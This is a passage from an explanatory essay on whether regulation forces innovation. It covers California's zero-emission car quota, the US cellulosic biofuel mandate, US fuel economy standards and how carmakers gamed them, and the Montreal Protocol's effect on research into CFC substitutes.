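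The batteries weren't ready. GM's production version of the Impact, the EV1, began with lead-acid batteries and a range of less than 100 miles. GM leased about 1,100 of them and later scrapped most. In 1995 an expert panel told the board that better batteries would not be available in quantity by 1998. The board weakened the quota several times:

- In 1996 it dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. In return, carmakers agreed to supply some demonstration vehicles and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationally.
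- In 1998 it let very clean petrol cars count towards part of the quota.
- In 2003, after carmakers had won a court injunction against the quota, it offered them an alternative under which the industry would build 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008.
- In 2008 it cut the number of zero-emission cars due in 2012–2014 from 25,000 to 7,500.

The first retreat is easy to defend, since enforcement could not have produced a good battery by 1998. But each retreat gave carmakers another reason to expect regulators to delay the next deadline.

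A market in credits survived. Each zero-emission car earns its maker credits, more if the car has a longer range, and a company that falls short of its quota can buy credits from one with a surplus. A company that makes only electric cars can sell nearly all of its credits, so the quota makes its petrol-car rivals subsidise it.

Tesla benefited most visibly. It reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, for the first quarter of 2013, but would have made a loss without the roughly $68 million it earned from zero-emission credits. The credits clearly helped Tesla survive, but it doesn't follow that the company owed its existence to the quota. Its founders started it in 2003, when the board was weakening the rule. Their first car, the Roadster, ran on nearly 7,000 small lithium-ion cells of the kind used in laptops. Tesla also received a $465 million federal loan in 2010, and its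 buyers could claim a federal tax credit.

The case for a wider effect on invention is weaker. Lee and colleagues credit the quota with prompting the development of electric cars and speeding up that of hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with a battery. They offer no patent evidence for this, since their patent counts cover emission controls and safety devices and have no separate category for batteries. In 1997 Toyota launched the first Prius hybrid in Japan, where California's quota didn't apply, although California was one of its main export markets.

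Counting battery patents wouldn't easily settle the question. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable electronics in 1991, and electronics companies had strong reasons to improve them regardless of California's rules. A rise in battery patents after 1990 could therefore come from work on camcorders and laptops. A convincing study would have to show that car-specific patents, or patents filed by the carmakers under the quota, rose when the board tightened the quota and fell when the board relaxed it.

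### Who may set the quota

The technology improved, but California's legal authority became the obstacle. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission limits for new cars. California can do so if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states can then copy its rules. Grist reports in *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* that states using California's standards accounted for 40% of new US car sales in 2022.

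A new administration can rescind or reinstate a waiver. The first Trump administration rescinded the one covering the zero-emission quota through 2025, and the Biden administration reinstated it in 2022 (Insurance Journal, 2025). California also adopted a much steeper quota for later years, starting at 35% of new cars in 2026 and rising to 100% in 2035 (Jones Day, *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues*, 2025). The EPA approved that quota in December 2024.

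In February 2025 the EPA reclassified this waiver and two others as "rules". Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can block a recent agency rule by a simple majority, and the agency generally can't issue substantially the same rule again. Congress voted to cancel all three waivers, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025).

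A year later the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including the one for the quota through 2025, and in July 2026 it reclassified another two. The federal district court in Washington says in *California v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* that this broke with the agency's historical practice. California says in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the EPA has granted it more than 75 waivers and that nobody had treated one as a rule in over 50 years. On 2 September the court ordered the EPA to withdraw or correct the 2026 reclassifications.

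That order is preliminary, and it doesn't revive the 2035 target, the subject of the earlier lawsuit. In late October the administration urged the federal appeals court in Washington to restore the EPA's move (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups backed the appeal in early November (Setty 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). California is enforcing its previous standards, which Grist says might keep carmakers from backtracking but won't force further cuts.

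California's original quota failed because its dates were too early for the available batteries. The 2035 quota's target of 35% in 2026 was demanding but didn't depend on a new invention, since about a quarter of new cars sold in the state in 2024 were already electric or plug-in hybrid. Carmakers never had to show whether they could reach 100%, because Congress removed the state's power to require it.

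### Cellulosic biofuel

The US Renewable Fuel Standard came much closer to a pure technological failure. Congress wanted fuel made from cellulose, the tough material in switchgrass and farm waste, because it would cause less greenhouse gas pollution than corn ethanol. Nobody was producing it commercially in 2007, when Congress set quotas rising from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022.

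The law required the EPA to forecast each year's production and, if the forecast was below the quota, to reduce the quota to match. The table compares the original quotas with the final requirements listed in the EPA's *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards*, in millions of gallons adjusted to the energy content of ethanol.

| Year | Quota set by Congress | Final EPA requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 |
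| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 |

Even the reduced requirements were too high at first. The EPA forecast 5 million actual gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, but output was zero in both years. For 2012 it forecast 8.7 million. The EPA had to start from the Energy Information Administration's estimate, which was lower, at 6.9 million, partly because that agency assumed new plants would run at a quarter of capacity in their first year. The EPA relied instead on start-up dates from plant owners.

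The American Petroleum Institute successfully challenged the 2012 forecast. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had deliberately leaned towards a high number to promote the biofuel industry's growth, fearing that a low one would depress the market for the fuel. The judges held that Congress had asked for a neutral prediction, because the yearly adjustment was meant to protect refiners from penalties for failing to buy fuel that didn't exist.

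The court still accepted technology forcing in general, repeating that an agency may base a standard on future technology if it identifies the main steps still needed and gives plausible reasons to think the industry can complete them in time. But it objected that this program put the pressure on the wrong companies. The judges paraphrased the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Refiners had to buy the fuel, but other companies had the expertise and the plants to make it.

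The distinction is useful but too sharp. Outside suppliers also did most of the work on the catalytic converter, and the obligation on carmakers gave those suppliers a market. But carmakers could choose among suppliers, test prototypes and redesign their engines around the device, whereas refiners, in the court's view, could contribute little except as captive customers. A guaranteed customer is also of little use to a producer that can't yet make the fuel at commercial scale.

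The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) lists several reasons for the shortfall, including limited technological progress, inadequate infrastructure, limited federal assistance and slow EPA approval of new ways to make the fuels. The EPA's requirements for 2010 and 2011 were far below Congress's quotas but still called for more cellulosic fuel than anyone produced, so weak enforcement doesn't explain the zero output in those years. The technology wasn't ready, and Congress had set its targets without any commercial production to judge them by.

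The rise in the table after 2013 is mostly due to a change in what the EPA counts as cellulosic fuel, rather than to success in making liquid cellulosic fuel. In July 2014 the agency began including certain biogas, such as gas from landfills. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) says that this gas, compressed or liquefied for use in vehicles, has driven most of the growth since, with only small volumes of liquid cellulosic fuel. The agency now expects producers to make more gas than the available vehicles can burn, so the number of vehicles that run on natural gas limits "cellulosic biofuel" in 2026 and 2027.

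## Did fuel economy standards improve cars or change how they were classified?

American carmakers always had ways to save fuel, whereas producers of cellulosic fuel had almost nothing to sell. The carmakers' engines and transmissions became steadily more efficient from 1980, but they used most of the improvement to sell heavier and more powerful vehicles. They could also meet part of the standard on paper, without saving fuel.

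Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975 to make the country less dependent on Middle Eastern oil, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). The standard for passenger cars began at 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in model year 1978, reached 27.5 mpg in 1985, and from 1990 stayed there for about two decades. The National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) notes that the statute requires NHTSA to set the "maximum feasible" level. This requirement ties the standards to what carmakers can already do or nearly do. They are performance standards, and for most of their history they demanded much less of engineers than the emission limits of 1970.

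### How the fleet average works

A carmaker has to meet the standard on average, not with every model. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, explains that each company has separate averages for domestic cars, imported cars and light trucks. Light trucks, which include pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles (SUVs), have a lower standard.

The average is harmonic, which means that it reflects the fuel a fleet burns per mile:

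fleet average = number of vehicles sold ÷ sum of (1 ÷ mpg of each vehicle)

Suppose a company sells equal numbers of two car models, one that gets 35 mpg and one that gets 22. If one of each drives 1,000 miles, they burn 28.6 and 45.5 gallons. That is 74 gallons for 2,000 miles, or 27.0 mpg, so the company misses a standard of 27.5. (The ordinary average of 35 and 22 is 28.5, which would have passed.) If the company persuades the regulator to classify the second model as a light truck, with a standard of 20.7 mpg, it meets both standards without changing either vehicle.

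| | Both models count as cars | The second counts as a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Car average (standard 27.5) | 27.0, misses | 35, complies |
| Truck average (standard 20.7) | No trucks | 22, complies |
| Fuel for 1,000 miles in each model | 74 gallons | 74 gallons |

The company now complies without saving any fuel. It could also add a 23 mpg car for every 35 mpg one and still average more than 27.5 mpg, so reclassifying a model can increase the amount of fuel a fleet burns.

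A company that missed the standard paid a fine of $55 per mpg for each car sold, so the half-mpg shortfall in the example would cost about $27.50 a car. A 2016 rule raised the fine to $140 per mpg. Several companies, including Mercedes, chose to pay the fine instead of complying. A company that beats its standard earns credits, which it can use in any of the next five model years. Companies could also sell credits to one another when the standards began to tighten again around 2010.

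### Where the efficiency gains went

To measure how much the technology improved, Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, collected data on nearly every car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 entries in all. In simplified form, his model is:

log(mpg) = term for the year + *a* × log(weight) + *b* × log(horsepower) + *c* × log(torque) + other features

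Torque, the engine's turning force, matters most for towing. The coefficients for cars associate 10% less weight with about 4.2% more miles per gallon, and 10% less horsepower with about 2.6% more. The term for the year measures how much further a vehicle of the same weight and power goes on a gallon than it would have in 1980.

By this measure, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% if vehicles had kept their 1980 weight, horsepower and torque, but it rose by 15%. Between 1980 and 2004, the average new car gained 80% in horsepower and about 12% in weight. Light trucks changed even more, and their horsepower nearly doubled between 1984 and 2004.

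Buyers' move from cars to light trucks cancelled much of the remaining gain. From 1980 to 2004, average fuel economy rose by 19.8% for new cars and 15.7% for new light trucks, but by less than 6.5% for the two combined, because light trucks went from about 20% of sales to over 51%.

The 60% is an estimate of what was technically possible, not of what a stricter rule would have achieved. Carmakers may also have spent more on technology per vehicle over the years, which the year terms would count as progress, though Knittel tested for this and thinks the bias is small.

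By his estimates, the technology kept improving by about 1.5% a year between 1990 and 2006, even though the car standard didn't rise. Carmakers added more valves per cylinder, valve timing that adjusts to driving conditions, and transmissions with more gears. They had a reason to keep improving engines because buyers paid for power. The fixed standard didn't freeze the technology, but it also gave carmakers no reason to use the improvements to save fuel.

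### Standards or petrol prices?

Car technology improved fastest in the early 1980s, at about 3.5% a year compared with an average of 1.9% for the whole period. Standards were rising then, but petrol was also expensive. Knittel tried to separate their effects by relating each year's progress to the petrol price and to the change in the standard.

Knittel found that, for cars, a 10% higher petrol price was associated with progress about 0.3 percentage points faster. A 10% higher standard was associated with progress about 1.1 points faster, but that estimate was only marginally significant. For light trucks, he found no significant effect of the standards. Knittel warns against reading too much into these results. They can't settle the matter because they rest on only 26 years of data, in which high prices and rising standards coincided.

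*The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption* (Klier and Linn, 2014) uses a better method because it compares companies as well as years. Petrol prices rise for every carmaker at once, but a new standard puts more pressure on a company whose vehicles are far from meeting it. If the standard matters, that company should improve its vehicles faster than its rivals do after the rule changes.

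They studied the American light-truck standards that regulators tightened in 2003, the standards for cars and trucks that followed from 2007, and the European limits on carbon dioxide from cars. First they estimated the lowest fuel consumption each model could achieve at a given horsepower and weight, and how that minimum changed from year to year. They call the rate of change the pace of technology adoption, and they tested whether it was faster at companies under more pressure. They also tested the direction of adoption, meaning whether companies gave up power or weight to save fuel.

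The table shows their estimates for a company that was one standard deviation further from the new standard than the average company, which puts it roughly in the worst-placed sixth.

| Vehicles | Effect on pace | Average pace | Effect on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US light trucks, 2007–2009 | 1.5 percentage points a year faster | 1.5% a year | 5% less fuel, mainly by giving up torque |
| US cars, 2010–2012 | 0.5 points faster | 1.4% a year | No clear effect |
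| European cars, 2008–2010 | 0.3 points faster | 2% a year | 2% lower emissions, by giving up power and weight |

The estimates for trucks are the most persuasive. Regulators tightened the truck standards first, and truck technology was the first to start improving faster. Car technology also improved twice as fast after 2007, but until 2010 the companies under most pressure didn't improve faster than the others, so petrol prices or the recession may explain the change in cars.

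Petrol prices could still distort the comparison if they hurt the companies furthest from the standard. Klier and Linn therefore let each market segment follow its own course after each rule change, depending on how much fuel its models used at the start. When they removed this control, the results barely changed, which suggests that prices don't explain them. They can't tell whether the standards caused a single jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

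Their measure also covers adoption, so it includes carmakers fitting known devices to more models as well as inventing new ones. For American light trucks, they estimate that buyers valued the power they gave up about as much as the fuel they saved.

Standards are also only one influence on carmakers' use of fuel-saving technology. In *The Effects of Market Size and Fuel Costs on Fuel-Saving Technology Adoption*, Klier, Linn and Zhou (2016) found a strong link between a vehicle's sales and how much of this technology its maker adopts. Expensive petrol can therefore affect adoption independently of standards, by shifting sales towards economical models.

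### Cars that count as trucks

Because the truck standard was much lower, carmakers had a strong incentive to get vehicles classed as trucks. The best-known case is Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback that went on sale in 2000. It qualified as a light truck under the rules of the time because its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat load floor. It raised the average fuel economy of Chrysler's trucks, so the company could sell less efficient trucks and still meet the standard.

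The definition is still generous. A vehicle counts as a non-passenger automobile if it can carry more than ten people, if its main purpose isn't carrying people, or if it can drive off-road. A third row of seats can help a vehicle qualify under the second criterion, even though it adds room for passengers. NHTSA now says the criteria no longer adequately separate passenger vehicles from those meant for cargo or rough ground. According to Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules*, the agency also says the criteria encouraged carmakers to alter vehicles so they would qualify as trucks.

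From model year 2030, the agency will drop the third-row criterion, add a test of how much work a vehicle can do, and require off-road vehicles to meet all four of its ground-clearance measures. It expects many minivans, SUVs and crossovers (SUVs built like cars) to be reclassified as passenger cars.

It is harder to say how much of the growth in truck sales the rules caused, because many buyers liked SUVs and the real price of petrol fell by 30% between 1980 and 2004. But the split standard clearly weakened the rule. As trucks took a larger share of sales, the average standard for all new vehicles hardly changed after 1983, even though Congress and NHTSA never cut the car standard below its 1983 level.

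### Credit for fuel that few drivers bought

Carmakers could also raise their averages by selling flexible-fuel vehicles, which run on petrol or on E85, a blend of 85% ethanol and 15% petrol. The rules credited these vehicles with far better mileage than they achieved. In 2002 carmakers sold more than 800,000 of them, but in January 2004 only 182 places in the country offered E85, according to Environmental Defense's *New Administration Policy Increases Oil Dependence And Global Warming*. The campaign group opposed a four-year extension of the credit, which could raise a company's average by up to 0.9 mpg.

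Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used the flexible-fuel loophole to estimate the cost of compliance, which carmakers have an incentive to exaggerate. A carmaker can raise its official average fuel economy slightly by improving its engines or by making more vehicles flexible-fuel. A profit-maximising carmaker uses whichever is cheaper until the next step costs the same either way. Outsiders can observe what the flexible-fuel equipment costs, so they can infer what the carmaker would have paid for a real improvement.

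By this method, tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost carmakers $9 to $27 per vehicle in the years before the study. So the standard put little pressure on them, which fits Knittel's finding that they had efficiency to spare. The estimate applies to a small change and assumes that carmakers used the loophole as far as was profitable. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, contrasts this estimate with work by Mark Jacobsen, who found that the standards imposed a substantial cost on American carmakers.

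### Targets that depend on size and weight

A single fuel economy standard is much easier to meet for a company that sells small cars than for one that sells large cars. Many governments therefore set an easier target for larger or heavier vehicles. Since about 2012, the American target has depended on a vehicle's footprint, roughly the area of the rectangle between its four wheels. Ito and Sallee (2015), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, explain that targets of this kind can be fairer and more efficient because they even out the cost of complying across companies.

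Under a footprint-based standard, a carmaker also gains less by making a car smaller, since the target gets stricter as the car shrinks. If enlarging a car costs less than improving its fuel economy, the carmaker has a reason to enlarge it. Footprint is harder to manipulate than weight, because moving the wheels apart requires redesigning the car, while a few kilograms of extra equipment are enough to make it heavier.

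Japan set fuel economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. In an invented example, cars under 1,250 kilograms must travel 16 kilometres per litre, and cars at or above that weight only 13. A 1,240-kilogram car that manages 14 kilometres per litre fails, but it passes if its maker adds 10 kilograms.

Economists can use the weight thresholds to detect manipulation. Without the rule, the number of cars should change smoothly with weight. If carmakers are adding weight to reach an easier target, many cars will sit at or just above each threshold. In an earlier draft of their study, Ito and Sallee report that 10% of Japanese vehicles cluster at the thresholds.

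Extra weight makes a car more dangerous to others in a crash and increases the fuel it burns. One estimate puts the harm from such effects at about $1,500 for each car whose weight the policy changed, or $700 million a year, which implies that carmakers altered roughly 470,000 cars a year. The smooth distribution of weights expected without the rule is also an estimate, but it's hard to explain clusters at the legal thresholds any other way.

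Carmakers also fine-tune fuel economy ratings. Sallee and Slemrod found that when a small change in a vehicle's rating would greatly change its tax or subsidy, carmakers adjusted ratings so that vehicles only just qualified for the better treatment.

### The test and the road in Europe

The European Union also based its target on weight, but carmakers found it cheaper to manipulate the test than the weight of the car. In 2007 the European Commission proposed limiting the average carbon dioxide from each company's new cars to 130 grams per kilometre, which would cut emissions by 18%. Because a car's carbon dioxide is proportional to the fuel it burns, this amounts to a fuel economy standard. The limit began to apply in 2012 and became fully binding in 2015. In simplified form it was:

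allowed average = 130 + 0.046 × (average weight of the company's cars in kilograms − 1,370)

An average SUV of 1,650 kilograms would therefore have a target of about 143 grams, and a compact car of 1,250 kilograms about 124. Germany, whose companies make heavier cars, had lobbied for a steep adjustment, while France and Italy wanted none.

Official average emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, from 147 to 126 grams, and most companies reached the target four years early. The cars hadn't become smaller, and their average weight rose by 1% and horsepower by 3%.

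To find out how much of the improvement was real, Reynaert applied Knittel's method to cars sold in seven countries from 1998 to 2011, once with the official ratings and once with fuel consumption on the road. The road figures came from his earlier work with James Sallee, which used odometer readings and fuel purchases from 22 million visits to petrol stations.

After the announcement, technology improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before in the official ratings, but only about 0.7 points faster on the road. Reynaert concludes that 30% of the extra improvement was real and 70% was gaming. That split applies only to the extra improvement after 2007, not to the whole 14% fall.

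Carmakers could game the laboratory test because they submitted a single, specially prepared car. They could tape over its gaps, fit low-resistance tyres, and use software that ran the engine differently during the test. Volkswagen's defeat device became a scandal over nitrogen oxides, but the same test also determined the carbon dioxide rating. The authorities in the car-producing countries failed to detect or stop the gaming in time.

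Several governments had also begun to tax new cars by their emissions after 2007, so comparing emissions before and after can't isolate the effect of the limit. Reynaert built a model of what buyers wanted and what improvements cost carmakers, mostly from data for the years before the announcement, and simulated the limit on its own. In the simulation, real emissions fell by 5%, against the target of 18%. With the same limit for every company regardless of the weight of its cars, they fell by 11%, because companies also changed prices to sell more low-emission cars. The losses to buyers and carmakers outweighed the value of the carbon saved. The policy had a small net benefit only when he also counted reductions in accidents, congestion and local pollution, and the fuel savings that buyers had undervalued.

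His findings weaken Klier and Linn's estimate that European standards sped up technology. That estimate relies on official emission rates, so much of the effect may not have occurred in actual driving.

### What is left of the American standards

After two decades without a rise in the car standard, Congress in 2007 required an average of at least 35 mpg for all new vehicles by 2020. The Obama and Biden administrations raised the requirements further, and the standards that NHTSA set in 2024 would have required about 49 mpg in 2031. NPR reports that in practice carmakers had to sell electric vehicles to offset their less efficient models or pay fines.

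In July 2025 Congress cut the fine to zero in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act but left the standards in place, so a company that misses them still breaks the rule and pays nothing. Fourteen months later NHTSA lowered the standards. The new rule took effect on 30 November 2026 and covers model years 2022 to 2031, so it also changes the standards for cars already on the road.

| Average required in model year 2031 | 2024 standards | New standards |
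|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 65.8 mpg | 40.2 mpg |
| Light trucks | 45.4 mpg | 26.4 mpg |
| All new vehicles | 49.3 mpg | 34.9 mpg |

The requirement for 2031 is now about the same as what Congress wanted by 2020. NHTSA based it on petrol and diesel vehicles, including hybrids that don't plug in. It says the law doesn't allow it to count electric cars or credits when it decides what is feasible. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), NHTSA presents the change as an end to "regulatory distortions" and argues that earlier standards pushed carmakers into designs that buyers didn't want.

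The evidence on truck classification and flexible-fuel vehicles supports part of that complaint, but NHTSA could have tightened the definition of a truck without lowering the standards. AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026), citing Reuters, reports the Transportation Department's estimate that the rule lowers a vehicle's up-front cost by about $1,289 but adds more than $1,600 in fuel costs over its life.

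Carmakers will also no longer be able to sell one another credits earned in model year 2028 or later. Companies that make only electric cars will lose a source of income, and NHTSA expects older credits to lose much of their value. Carmakers that invested in beating the standards will therefore lose part of the return they had counted on.

California and 25 other states, counties and cities have sued over the new rule, and environmental and consumer groups have sued separately. They are likely to argue that the standards fall short of the "maximum feasible" level. Even if they win, carmakers that miss a higher standard would pay nothing unless Congress restored the fine.

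Petrol prices still give carmakers some reason to improve fuel economy. Petrol cost close to $4.50 a gallon in late September 2026, and buyers who pay that much may want economical cars whatever the rule requires. But prices also fall, as they did after the early 1980s, and drivers save no extra money for exposing other people to fewer emissions.

Carmakers redesign engines only every seven to ten years, but Congress and NHTSA removed the fine and cut the standards in less than a year and a half. A later administration could tighten the standards again, so a company that starts work on an engine now has to decide how efficient to make it without knowing which standard will apply when the engine goes on sale, or whether there will be a fine for missing it. The economist Sue Helper told NPR that the weaker rules would give American companies less practice at making the cars that foreign buyers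 will want.

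## Did the ozone treaty cause the substitutes for CFCs or follow them?

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and by 1992 they had replaced the cut with a ban. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates that world production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade. Supporters of technology forcing count the treaty among their best examples. Sceptics reply that the chemical companies already had substitutes, so the treaty required only what they were ready to do.

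### One family of chemicals, many uses

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they were cheap to make. Refrigerator makers first used them in 1928 to replace toxic or flammable coolants. Other industries later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foams, and as solvents to clean microchips.

The stability that makes CFCs safe to handle also lets them reach the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a repeating cycle:

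chlorine atom + ozone → chlorine monoxide + oxygen molecule

chlorine monoxide + oxygen atom → chlorine atom + oxygen molecule

Destroying an ozone molecule leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of them. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Clouds that form in extremely cold air over Antarctica speed up the destruction, which is why a "hole" opens there each spring.

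A few companies made the CFCs for all these uses, so governments could limit production and trade instead of measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators. But each industry still needed its own replacement. Deodorant makers could switch to a pump or a roll-on, while air conditioner makers needed a new fluid that boiled at the right temperature and was safe in a home.

### Which came first

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978, and several other countries did the same. Lee and colleagues credit the restrictions on aerosols with two innovations, new propellants and new pump sprays, both cheaper than what they replaced. But Dugoua thinks the aerosol bans cost almost nothing and needed little research. Her patent data can't settle this disagreement, because they cover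 chemicals for foams, refrigeration and solvents but not pumps or propellants.

CFCs were harder to replace in uses other than aerosols. In the late 1970s some producers began research on chemical substitutes, including DuPont, which made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States. In 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze these remaining uses, but the industry blocked the proposal, and the next year an administration strongly opposed to regulation took office. The producers ended their research at around the same time. According to Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, on which Dugoua draws, they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Few customers would pay that much while CFCs were still legal.

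Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but the outcome of the treaty talks was uncertain until the last minute, according to the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled opponents in his administration. Britain, the leading opponent in Europe, gave up the presidency of the European Community. That left Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which all wanted limits, to lead the Community's negotiators. In March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed, scientists established that CFCs caused the hole, and DuPont announced that it would phase out its production of CFCs.

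| Year | What governments did | Where the substitutes stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US ban on most aerosol uses | Pumps and other propellants were cheap |
| 1980–81 | No limit on other uses | Producers stopped their research |
| 1987 | Montreal: 50% cut by 1998 | Chemists knew the likely molecules, but industry had not adapted most of them |
| 1990 | London: complete phase-out by 2000 | Patenting had risen clearly since 1989 |
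| 1992 | Copenhagen: phase-out moved forward to 1996 | Companies were patenting substitutes at several times the earlier rate |

The dates in the table apply to richer countries. Developing countries got more time and a Multilateral Fund to help pay for the change. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029.

### How governments could revise the schedule

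The treaty's drafters expected to revise it. Governments can use an "adjustment" to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without further ratification. To add a new group of chemicals, they need an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

Expert panels report regularly on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The technology panel works through committees on particular uses, such as foams and medical products, and many committee members come from companies that make or use the chemicals. Governments therefore learn things that a regulated industry normally keeps to itself. Companies can also use their seats to make a difficult change look impossible, though this is harder when a committee includes both a producer and its customers.

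The phase-out also allowed exemptions for "essential uses", which a country could request if a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main case. Each exemption covered one product, so inhaler makers got more time while the deadline for refrigerators stayed in place. Inhaler makers still kept looking for a replacement. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an asthma spray that uses one of the new chemicals.

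The treaty's trade rules made its limits hard to avoid. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban imports from them of goods made with CFCs. Companies therefore gained little by moving production to a country that hadn't joined, and those that paid for substitutes had less reason to fear cheaper foreign rivals. The economist Scott Barrett has suggested that these measures solved the treaty's enforcement problem.

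### The argument that the substitutes were already there

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that a treaty was "largely in the interest of American manufacturers", who had already begun moving to safe alternatives. The *New York Times* had likewise attributed much of the treaty's success to readily available substitutes in 2002.

The chemistry gives some support to the view that the substitutes came before the treaty. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, with hydrogen produces HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon. Replacing both produces HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine to destroy ozone. Chemists had been patenting compounds of both kinds since the 1930s, and two of the candidate substitutes were in production before the treaty, one of them on a large scale.

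Economic theory supports the same view. In Barrett's 1994 model, each country pays for its own pollution cuts while every country shares the benefit, so each is tempted to let the others pay. In the model, a large agreement lasts only when cuts are cheap, and countries would then have made most of them anyway. Economists have often cited the Montreal Protocol as an example. In 1987 the EPA estimated that the benefits to the United States, mostly from avoided cancers, far exceeded the costs to industry.

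But before companies could sell the new compounds, they still had to find cheap ways to make them in bulk, test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to them. The same companies had stopped their earlier research in 1981 because they judged that substitutes would be too expensive to compete with CFCs. That is good evidence that they wouldn't have done this work without a rule.

DuPont may well have expected to gain from the treaty. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a company with strong research could hope to do well in a market for more expensive substitutes. That helps explain why a producer might support a treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty was unnecessary, because the substitutes had little market until governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

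### What the patents and articles show

Dugoua made the first quantitative test of whether the treaty increased research. She listed 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, 12 of them from an industry-related scientific report of 1988. She collected every name for each molecule (HCFC-22 has about 40) and searched for those names in American patents and a large database of scientific articles. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules.

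Few of these documents date from before 1987, and the numbers rise steeply afterwards. Chemical research might have been growing in general, so she compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants. They have similarly varied industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. From that list she chose the 28 whose patent and article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. In simplified form, her model is:

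documents on a molecule in a year = usual level for that molecule + term for that year + *b* × (1 for a substitute after 1987, otherwise 0)

The coefficient *b* measures how much more the substitutes gained after 1987 than the comparison chemicals did. The patent data end in 1992 and the article data in 1995, before new American rules on the hazardous pollutants could distort the comparison.

| Method | Extra patents a year | Extra articles a year |
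|---|---|---|
| Each substitute compared with the 28 chemicals | About 21 per molecule, nearly 400% more than before | About 13 per molecule, 576% more |
| All substitutes together, compared with a weighted mix of chemicals | 84 in total, about 135% more | 49 in total, about 177% more |

The lower estimates are safer to rely on because the second method counts each patent only once. About 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule, and the first method counts those once per molecule. The second method also compares the substitutes with the mix of chemicals that best matches their earlier record.

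Even by the lower figure, patenting more than doubled, but this response was not unusual for the expected rise in CFC prices. A 1983 estimate was that freezing production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. On that basis, each 10% increase in the expected price went with about 1.4% to 2.7% more patents, which is broadly in line with how inventors have responded to energy prices.

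The comparison would exaggerate the effect if companies had moved chemists from work on the hazardous pollutants to work on the substitutes. Dugoua found little sign of this, since three-quarters of the organisations with patents on substitutes had none on the main comparison chemicals. Her test can't show whether research in other fields suffered.

### Did companies hide their inventions?

Dugoua counted patents month by month and found a gradual rise, with no burst after the treaty was signed in September 1987. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, filed most of theirs after 1989. This suggests that producers were not holding back substitutes they had developed in the 1970s until a treaty created a market. If they had been, they should have filed a burst of patents soon after the signing, before a competitor could patent the same thing.

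Within weeks of the signing, both companies did file some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on a few techniques. But of the 566 companies that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents.

Consumer pressure from public alarm about the ozone hole is unlikely to have been the main cause. Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes with no consumer uses, such as those for industrial chillers and precision cleaning, and patenting rose sharply for almost all of them too. But the science could also have spurred patenting by changing what companies expected. Once researchers had tied the hole to CFCs in 1988, any chemical company could see that stricter limits were likely, whatever the 1987 treaty required. Dugoua's estimates cover the treaty, its first two revisions and the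 national laws that put them into effect, and can't separate the effect of the original 50% cut from that of later changes.

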